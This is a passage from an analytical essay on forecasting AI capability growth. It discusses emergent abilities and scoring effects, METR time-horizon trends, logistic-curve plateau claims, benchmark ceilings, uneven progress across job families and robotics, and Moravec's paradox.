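Once spending stops growing, capability can keep growing linearly only if something else supplies the 38% of the slope that came from spending. If chips keep improving 1.5-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year instead of threefold, or 1.8 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. On Todd's figures, AI would have to make researchers nearly five times as productive for that to happen. A smaller boost would bend the line down, and a larger one would bend it up. To keep the line straight, the boost would also have to arrive as spending slowed, and then keep growing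 as ideas became harder to find.

Forces like these have balanced for a long time before. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement in computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Chip research became harder, companies put more people on it, and the trend stayed nearly straight on a logarithmic scale for decades. Chip companies helped keep it straight by planning their products around the trend and spending what they needed to stay on it. AI companies have similar reasons to spend more when progress slows, but they are already increasing their spending far faster than the world economy can grow. They may be able to add researchers more easily, since at present growth rates the same budget could run 18 times as many AI systems as researchers after about fifteen months. It is much less certain that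 those researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments.

Even a small imbalance matters over such a long period. Suppose that effective compute starts out growing tenfold a year, and that every tenfold increase raises its growth rate by 10%. Mathematically, effective compute becomes infinite after ten and a half years. If every tenfold increase instead lowers the growth rate by 10%, effective compute grows by a factor of 10^12 over twenty-four years, rather than the 10^24 it would reach at a constant rate, and capability gains half as much as it would under linear growth.

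## Does the record show jumps or a plateau?

The ECI and METR's time horizon each combine many tasks into one number, so a smooth trend in either could hide sudden changes in particular skills. Nobody could forecast such a skill by extending its past scores. If a trend is nearing a ceiling, a forecaster who extends it will expect too much of every skill at once. The evidence for jumps in individual skills is fairly good, at least in small models, but the best-known claim of a plateau, from February 2026, fits later measurements badly.

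### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They compared models mainly by how much computation was used to train them. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23.

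Flat scores were also a poor guide to later progress. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance after training with about 3 × 10^23 operations. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 2.5 × 10^24 training operations and no major change of design.

Wei and colleagues did not think each ability had a fixed threshold. In one experiment, training models to follow written instructions helped only models with at least about 68 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Other researchers soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different type.

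### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent. The model then gets the whole task right with probability p^L. The table shows the result for twenty steps.

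| Accuracy per step | Whole task correct | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 0.02 |

On a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers, a model's score rises from 12% to 82% as its accuracy per step increases from 0.90 to 0.99. A test that counts mistakes shows steady improvement throughout the table.

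Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect without any chain of steps. If a model gives the right option a probability of 24% and a wrong one 26%, it picks the wrong one and scores zero on that question. If the right option gains a few percentage points, the model picks it and scores full marks. Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice marking and exact matching of the answer accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests.

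They then re-marked GPT-3's answers on two arithmetic tasks by counting wrong characters, and the jumps became gradual gains. They also wrote more test questions, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions. On the larger tests, even the smallest models did better than chance.

Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem themselves. On six of their tasks, larger models assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers, even among small models that scored near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because no one could use it to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

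For automation, sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the right measure. A payroll run with two errors is of little use to a company that cannot check the intermediate steps. On such a task, steady progress in accuracy per step would make the machine useful suddenly. A change in how the company works could have the same effect without any progress in AI. For example, a checking program might catch every wrong step and give the model one more try at each. If the second try is independent of the first, accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, and success on a 20-step task rises from 12% to 82%.

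### Jumps that better scoring did not remove

Later experiments found that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams at different points in their training. It scored them by accuracy and by two partial-credit measures based on the probability of the right answer. All three scores began to improve only after the model's loss, its error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level.

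Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance plays a large part in whether a model of a given size gains a skill. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting values, then gave them longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The split remained when the researchers used a score that gives partial credit. As the models got larger, the share in the successful group rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump because one model happened to be in the failing group and the next in the successful one.

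They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reset the last part of the smallest model 80 times, retraining it each time on data that was 10% exam questions. Some runs scored near 0% because the model never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

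Researchers partly understand what changes inside a model during such a jump. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed models with 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random starts at each size. One test measured whether the models could continue a repeated sequence of text. This ability appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models. Some of the smaller models never acquired it. When the ability appeared, so did new attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model draws on to predict the next one. When the researchers copied those patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

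Skills can also depart from a smooth trend without jumping. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or rose abruptly. The same test could look smooth in one laboratory's experiments and irregular in another's. All these experiments used small models, because training a frontier model even twice to measure the effect of chance would be extremely expensive.

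### From single skills to the frontier

Single skills can jump while overall capability rises in a straight line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, gives the simplest case. A hidden score rises with the logarithm of a model's scale, as z = a·log s + b, and the model passes a test once z exceeds the test's threshold. The test result jumps from 0 to 1 even though the score rises smoothly. With a thousand such tests at evenly spaced thresholds, the average result would climb in steps of a tenth of a percentage point and would look like a straight line on a chart.

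A jump in the average requires many skills to improve at once. Reasoning models probably caused one in 2024. Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, is a more recent candidate. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the size of this possible jump in its title, but warns that the model might be an outlier and that a different announcement date would have changed the result.

METR's measurements cannot show whether AI capability is jumping or has reached a plateau. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put Claude Mythos's time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, two months of ordinary progress would raise those 12 hours to 17, and eight months' worth would raise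 them to 48. Both figures are inside the interval, so the measurement is consistent with either ordinary progress or a jump.

### A turning point in June 2025

The best-known case for a plateau uses METR's own data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve is steepest on June 6, 2025, so on this reading, yearly gains in hours were already shrinking when the paper appeared.

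The paper doesn't state the ceiling, but a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so other measurements can give a rough value. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) lists METR's estimates of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, which were released on either side of the inflection date. That puts the halfway point at about 1 hour 43 minutes and the ceiling at about three and a half hours.

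The logistic curve fitted the 15 horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did, with a typical error of about 5 minutes rather than 18. But Ge and colleagues measured these errors in units of time, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. Predicting double GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes gives an error of 3.5 minutes, while missing GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by only 10% gives an error of almost 14 minutes, which counts about 15 times as much once squared. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a given percentage error counts equally for every model, so its fit did not minimize the errors that Ge and colleagues compared.

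The comparison also used the same points to fit the curves and to test them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous one of their own.

### Several S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why growth could look exponential and still be about to stop. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two abilities:

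horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Base ability comes from a model's size, data and general training. Reasoning ability comes from the extra training that reasoning models receive, and is zero for other models. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fitted version, growth in base ability began to slow on November 21, 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out. The turning point for reasoning ability was still to come, on June 6, 2026.

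They prove a theorem about a simplified version that multiplies k S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. Before the first turning point, the product grows exponentially. Between the first and the last, it keeps growing, but more slowly each time another curve flattens. After the last, it is almost flat.

If three technologies each double capability every year in their early phase, together they multiply it by eight each year. When the first levels off, the yearly factor drops to four, and when the second does, it drops to two. Growth stops when the third levels off. Someone who measured only the total could mistake any of the three growth periods for lasting exponential growth.

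In the theorem, the growth rate can only fall, because every curve is present from the start. In METR's data, growth has sped up instead, with doubling times becoming shorter since 2024. The fitted model can reproduce some acceleration because it switches reasoning on partway through. The theorem leaves out such late arrivals, which a forecast most needs to get right.

### Why the early part of an S-curve hides its ceiling

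The algebra supports METR's objection that the early part of a logistic curve leaves its ceiling almost undetermined. Let E be the value that an exponential curve would have reached by a given date. A logistic curve with ceiling K that starts out along the same path has the value

h = E / (1 + E/K).

When E is 5 hours, a ceiling of 100 hours gives a horizon h of 4.76 hours, and a ceiling of 1,000 hours gives 4.98 hours. That difference of less than 5% is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.5, a model in this range, for which the interval spanned more than a factor of four.

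This objection doesn't fully answer Ge and colleagues, who found that the data already included the turning point. If they were right, METR was no longer looking at only the early part of the curve. But their evidence for the turn came from the handful of models released since late 2024, whose horizons, measured in hours, rose in a nearly straight line. That line could be the middle of a logistic curve or a short piece of one of many curves that never level off.

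### Later models and the fitted ceiling

METR had measured a horizon above the fitted ceiling before the paper came out. In December 2025, it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses this figure. It was weak evidence against the ceiling at first because METR's interval around the estimate was very wide, but later models exceeded the ceiling by much more.

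| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 50 min | Upper end about 21 h | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | At least 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | Not reported | About 12 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Those for GPT-6 Astra come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. The last multiple assumes a 40-hour week.

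Part of the gap arises because Ge and colleagues used METR's older task set. The newer set raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same percentage puts it at 5.3 hours, level with the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. That is still well below the interval for Mythos Preview, so the single logistic curve failed within a few months.

The multiplied model did better. It stays close to METR's original exponential until early July 2026, then levels off. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 6 hours at the model's second turning point in June. The contribution of reasoning can at most double after that, so if base ability had nearly flattened by then, the ceiling is about 12 hours on the old tasks and 19 on the new ones. GPT-6 Astra exceeded 19 hours within months, and Faisal reports that horizons were still doubling about every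 3.6 months.

Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential growth needs new breakthroughs to continue, so defenders of the multiplied model could say that another new method arrived in 2026. But adding a curve after every surprise lets the model fit any past record without predicting the next surprise.

Cotra's forecast shows that the exponential was also too low. In January 2026 she expected the best horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The older trend alone implied a little under 20 hours. By early March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

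The doubling time does not appear to depend heavily on how METR times people, which supports these comparisons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would shift the old and new horizons together, so the record would still not show a plateau.

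### Ceilings that belong to the test

Benchmark scores have to level off eventually, whatever happens to the ability they measure. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many disciplines, have risen most of the way to 100% in under two years. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools such as search.

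That is a gain of 66 percentage points in 22 months, or 3.5 on the log-odds scale. If ability kept improving at the same pace on that scale, the score would reach about 99% after another 22 months, a gain of only 25 points. Mistakes in the answer key would flatten the scores even sooner. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 95%.

Time horizons have no upper limit, but a given set of tasks can measure them only up to a certain length. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR (2026) reports that this lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Cotra noted that by March the strongest models had nearly reached the limit of what even the larger set could measure.

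Real work can have such a ceiling too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the benchmark trends. Naam looks at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Extending METR's trend with ECI scores gives a length of 26.7 hours for September 1, 2026. His central estimate from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. He also finds that the length in OpenAI's data grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

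This is the best recent evidence that benchmarks overstate progress, but an 80% success standard is hard to apply to unscreened work, because some requests lack necessary information and others are impossible. If a quarter of requests fail for such reasons, agents can never succeed more than 75% of the time, and their 80% horizon stays near zero however capable they become. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his analysis. At lower success rates, OpenAI's agents improved quickly between March and October.

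A score of zero is as hard to interpret as a score near the top. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. Because this scoring is also all-or-nothing, the models would have received the same zero whether they were far from producing a useful evaluation or only slightly short of it.

### What a series of S-curves means for 2050

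Although the fitted ceilings were wrong, progress may still consist of a series of S-curves, in which each method brings fast gains, then smaller ones, until a new method takes over. The average pace over several decades depends on how much each method improves capability and how often a new one arrives. If every method eventually multiplies capability by M, and a new one arrives every τ years, the logarithm of capability rises by ln M / τ a year on average, so its long-run trend is a straight line with waves around it.

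Suppose each method eventually multiplies the time horizon by 100. At 5 ECI points per doubling, each would add about 33 points. For comparison, the record ECI score rose by about 37 points between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, though larger base models and other improvements also contributed.

| Years between new methods | Average ECI points a year | New methods by 2050 |
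|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 14 | 10 |
| 5 | 6.6 | About 5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2 or 3 |

Keeping up the pace of recent reasoning models until 2050 would therefore take about ten more methods of this size. The past record gives little evidence about whether that is likely. If large-scale training on text and training in reasoning were the only two such methods of the past eight years, and new methods arrive at random, a standard 95% interval for the average gap between methods runs from about one year to 33 years. An average gap of 33 years could mean no new method by 2050, while a gap of about one year would mean about 22.

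Ge and colleagues leave the question to experts in the field, since it can't be answered by fitting a curve to past horizons. AI that helps with research could shorten the gaps between new methods, while limits on computing power could reduce how much each method adds. Both would change the average slope but might not show up in a chart of the latest models.

The dates when particular tasks become automatable would be less evenly spaced than the average trend implies. Suppose current methods level off at a horizon of 200 hours and new methods arrive ten years later. A 190-hour task could become technically automatable before the plateau, while a 210-hour task would not become so until about a decade later. A straight line through the same period would put the two dates only months apart.

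## Do all kinds of task improve at the same rate?

The 190-hour task had to be automated before the 210-hour one because both were on the same scale. As long as all tasks share one scale and AI capability only rises, the shape of growth affects when each task is automated, and therefore how many are automated by 2050, but not the order.

If tasks improve at different rates, the order in which they are automated can change. In an invented example, machine advantage at drafting leases starts at 60% of the threshold it has to reach and gains 1 percentage point a year, while machine advantage at pruning fruit trees starts at 30% of its threshold and gains 4 points a year.

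| Year | Drafting leases | Pruning fruit trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | 30% |
| 2036 | 70% | 70% |
| 2043 | 77% | 98% |
| 2050 | 84% | 126% |

The lines cross in 2036. Machines take over pruning during 2043 but don't take over lease drafting until 2066. A forecaster who applied the average pace of 2.5 points to both tasks would expect lease drafting to be automated in 2042 and pruning in 2054. The forecaster would have the average pace right but would wrongly expect that in 2050 machines had taken over lease drafting and not pruning.

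A difference in starting level affects the forecast less than a difference in rate. If both tasks gained 4 points a year, pruning would reach any given threshold seven and a half years after lease drafting. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the tasks that AI does badly today are also improving more slowly.

### Thousands of text-based tasks

The broadest evidence on this comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a paper by the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers used GPT-4 to pick out the O*NET tasks on which a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time, which were about 63% of the 18,786 listed. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of these tasks, and five models from a pool of 41 answered each example in at most 700 words.

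People with at least six months' experience in the occupation scored the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept the work without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

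The title describes two ways AI progress could reach workers. In a crashing wave, AI does nearly all tasks up to a certain length and almost none beyond it. Each better model raises that limit, and workers whose tasks were just beyond it see AI quickly go from failing to succeeding at them. In a rising tide, AI's success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer, and each better model does somewhat better at tasks of every length.

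In the MIT data, success falls gradually with task length, from 60% to about 53% when a task is ten times as long. On METR's software tasks, the same kind of curve drops from 60% to about 34%. The MIT researchers doubt that errors in the reported task lengths explain the gap, because the lengths would typically have to be off by more than a factor of five. They think the gap more likely arises because METR's tasks are more deterministic, such as finding a particular bug, while the MIT tasks are open-ended and draw on a wider mix of skills.

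The study's design may also flatten the curve. Each example had to fit all the information needed into about 150 words. This excluded long tasks that involve searching through files or going back and forth with colleagues, which may be the tasks AI does worst.

### Do the job families rise together?

Success varied between groups of occupations, which O*NET calls job families. The table shows some of these families. The last column gives the change in the log-odds of success when a task is ten times as long.

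| Job family | Accepted without edits | Average task length | Effect of tenfold length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | None detectable |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | None detectable |

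Repair ranks first only because the study includes tasks such as a mechanic's written reports but leaves out purely physical ones, such as work on the engine.

Newer models outperformed older ones by a similar amount in most job families, with a few exceptions, and by nearly the same amount at every task length. Larger models, however, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. A single rate of improvement over time is therefore a fair approximation for this kind of work. The researchers estimate that the best models' log-odds of success rose by 0.411 a year. At that pace, the gap between legal work and repair paperwork equals about two years of progress, so the order of the families would hardly matter to a forecast for 2050.

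On tasks that take people about 1.5 hours, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The fitted trend is linear in log-odds, so the success rate rises more slowly as it nears 100%. The next table extends this trend from 60% in mid-2024.

| Mid-year | Success rate | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60.0% | – |
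| 2026 | 77.3% | 17.3 points |
| 2028 | 88.6% | 11.3 points |
| 2030 | 94.6% | 6.0 points |
| 2032 | 97.6% | 3.0 points |

Someone who instead extended the early gains of about 9 percentage points a year would reach 100% before the end of 2028.

The table's figure for 2030 is within the researchers' projection of 88% to 97%. That range falls to 78% to 91% if the work has to be better than an average worker's. The researchers call these figures an upper bound because the projections assume that progress continues at its recent pace. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so the study doesn't test whether the models of 2026 kept to the trend. The 37% of O*NET tasks that GPT-4 screened out, most of them physical, could follow quite different trends.

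### Late starters and slow improvers

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares more varied skills. It estimates how long people need for the questions in nine existing benchmarks, then calculates time horizons from the scores of leading models. Where it has only a model's overall score, it assumes success falls with task length as steeply as on METR's own software tasks.

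| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Visual computer use means working through the screen, as a person does with a mouse. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is only 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of about two years, which matches METR's estimate.

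Driving is different because the gap keeps growing. METR measured driving by the average time between failures, so the length of its horizon can't be compared with the others, but its growth rate can. In two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 64, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by a factor of about 2.3, so the ratio between them increases about 28-fold.

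METR expects AI's time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the horizon on one kind of task is 1,000 times shorter than on the leading tasks, it is about ten doublings behind. It would reach the leading tasks' current level in a little over three years if it doubles every four months, and in almost 17 years if it doubles every 20 months.

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But visual computer use was its only example of a skill with a very short horizon, so it couldn't tell whether such skills usually catch up or stagnate. Visual computer use has kept improving. In 2025, models could manage only computer work that takes people a few minutes at most. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of computer use,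 compared with 65.7% for the company's previous model. It also took about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75.

Doubling times can mislead when comparing domains where success falls with task length at different rates. On the MIT tasks, the length that AI could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which seems faster than in software. Yet success on any given task rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. These figures are consistent because success on the MIT tasks hardly falls with length, so a year's small improvement in log-odds offsets a 22-fold increase in length. If success fell as steeply as it does on METR's tasks, the same improvement would offset only a 2.4-fold increase, and the doubling time would be nine or ten months. The MIT researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

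The benchmarks METR compared are also unrepresentative. They are cheap to run and score, which makes them easier to improve on through training. They also contain almost nothing from management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR points out that when any field is fully automated will probably depend on the last few skills to be automated, and those are the least likely to have a benchmark.

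### Robots before and after September 2026

At the start of 2026, physical work looked like a clear case of slow improvement. That February, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks. Robots were already picking varied items in warehouses and inspecting underwater sites commercially, and were delivering food and carrying passengers through an airport in pilot schemes. The other ten, including folding laundry, cleaning a kitchen and assembling furniture, had got no further than "validated in lab". No general-purpose robot had cooked pasta or made a salad. Robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as people, but Rivière and Denain thought the bigger obstacle was that few could cope with objects and rooms they had not trained on.

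Then a general language model turned out to be good at controlling robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was impressive after five iterations. On RoboDojo, a simulated test of handling objects, a model from the previous generation had succeeded 0.88% of the time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.48% of the time with the same controls. Other teams raised its success rate to between 38% and 85% by adding tools, guidance or time.

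AI models also improved at controlling real robots. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot and repeats each task 30 times. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which AI had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts.

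Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) uses results from the company's index of robot benchmarks to rate systems on one scale, much as chess federations rate players. For two years, the leading system's odds of beating a fixed opponent doubled about every five months, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. In rating points, the pace rose from about 290 a year to about 1,250.

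AI made no measurable progress on tasks that need precision between August 2025 and August 2026, and then the leading model's odds of success rose 21-fold in three months. A forecaster who extended the trend from that first year would have concluded that machines would never do these tasks.

The new slope is no safer to extend, because it covers less than three months and two models released within eight days of each other account for 281 points of the rise. Systems built specially for robots have stayed on the slower trend. But the results show that different skills need not follow the same trend. Across 21 language models, those that are better at coding are usually better at controlling robots, yet GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control score is 382 points above what its coding scores predict. Playground suggests that developers have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though public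 results can't confirm this.

Performance also varies between physical tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in every attempt at the abacus and the toy piano, and in 61 of its 100 attempts overall. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

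Success in a simulator is also weak evidence of usefulness. Many simulators pause while the model computes its next action. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a test of eight models on difficult city routes, in which the rate of safe success fell from 19.8% to 0.7% without this pause. The best language model on one real-robot benchmark fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and Playground calculates that each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. A person paid $30 an hour would need to work on the task for nearly four hours to cost as much.

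Nobody has a scale that shows how far physical work lags behind office work overall. Time horizons may not provide one, because human working time may be a poor measure of difficulty for robots, as Fithian notes. For example, most machines can't fold a shirt, which takes a person seconds.

### Work that software cannot check

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives four reasons why AI has advanced so fast in software. The model can read and change everything as text, a program can check the result, examples are plentiful, and developers can copy the working environment thousands of times for practice. Robotics lacks all four to some degree. Fifty people spent a year collecting one well-known robot dataset, which contains about 350 hours of movement.

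The review emphasises a "verifier's rule" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, AI should improve more slowly at tasks that need human judgement than at programming, and the gap between the two should widen. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the WeirdML benchmark, which fits a broader version of this idea, that skills improve fastest where developers concentrate their training.

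There is good evidence that AI does worse when its work is hard to check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when the assessment covers the whole piece of work instead of only what a program can test. In a robot experiment that the review describes, researchers stopped the tools from revealing whether an attempt had succeeded, so the systems had to judge for themselves when they had finished. One system's average score fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and the other's from 42.0 to 26.1.

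These results all measure performance at one time, so they don't show that AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to check. The MIT study suggests that for some of this work it doesn't. Success rates rose at a similar pace across most job families, although no program could mark the answers. Computer and mathematical work, where automatic checks are most common, had a lower success rate than office support, though its tasks were also much longer. However, the MIT tasks were self-contained, and an experienced worker could judge each answer on reading it. It is still unknown whether AI improves as quickly at work whose quality becomes clear only later, such as making a hiring decision or setting a company's strategy.

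### Moravec's paradox

The best-known rule for predicting the order of automation also comes from Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which has been refining perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is new and people are still bad at it.

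Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, turned this into a forecast. He first asked what evolution could have contributed. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to describe, but the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes. Genes can therefore specify only the brain's general design and how it learns, not what it knows.

Erdil estimates that today's leading models use at least as much computation as a brain does in 30 years of learning, and far more data. Since people are still better at many things, the brain must have better algorithms for them. Evolution would have refined those algorithms most for skills that are both old and important for survival.

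People differ little in skills that evolution has strongly optimized, so he suggested that a large gap between typical and outstanding performers, given equal training, is a sign that AI will learn the skill early. He therefore expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, digital art and parts of management before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He also expected tasks with large amounts of training data to be automated sooner. Teachers and pharmacists could also be automated before plumbers, because their jobs need little dexterity even though they are done in person.

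*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on the website Normal Tech, argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it predicts nothing. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The paradox looks true because the problems they choose are mostly easy for one and hard for the other.

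The essay also points to computer vision, once a standard example of a skill that evolution had made hard to copy. Around 2012, AI suddenly became much better at recognising objects, thanks to methods that researchers had largely worked out in the 1980s and graphics chips fast enough to run them. The essay suggests that robotics could see a similar surprise. GPT-6 Astra may have been one. But the essay argues that reasoning is easy for machines only in closed settings such as chess. In law, for example, AI can't write millions of arguments and find out at once which are good.

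The point about selection is a strong objection to the claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is weaker against Erdil's version, which ranks tasks by their evolutionary history and the available data instead of by how hard people find them. The order so far also matches his forecast. By late 2026, AI was proving long-standing conjectures and writing most of the code at leading AI companies, while robots still couldn't load a dishwasher reliably. But we would see the same order if AI improved fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, since software can test a program or a formal proof.

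The two explanations give different predictions for tasks that are new in evolutionary terms but hard to check, such as managing a company or writing a good novel. Erdil expects AI to do much of this work early, while the verifier's rule implies that AI will do it late. The predictions also differ for manual tasks whose results are easy to check. With the simulated humanoid, checking that the laundry is in the machine is as easy as checking the sum on the abacus, yet AI mastered only the abacus. This supports Erdil's explanation, although soft cloth is also hard to handle for reasons unrelated to evolution.

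A forecast to 2050 needs the rates of improvement as well as a correct ranking of tasks. Erdil's order would hold whether machines took over plumbing three or thirty years after programming, but only with the three-year gap would both be automated by 2050.

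## When would tasks be automated under each growth shape?

A forecaster can turn a rate of improvement into a date only after choosing a growth shape. Software is the best field for a worked example because METR has measured time horizons there for several years. The example gives illustrative dates for when AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person a working month (160 hours), a working year (2,000 hours) or ten working years (20,000 hours). These dates cover only what AI could do, and companies may take years longer to adopt it.

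### Four paths from one starting point

All four paths start in mid-2026 with a time horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

- On the linear path, the horizon gains 14 hours a year. It was about 2 hours in mid-2025, so this repeats the previous year's gain.
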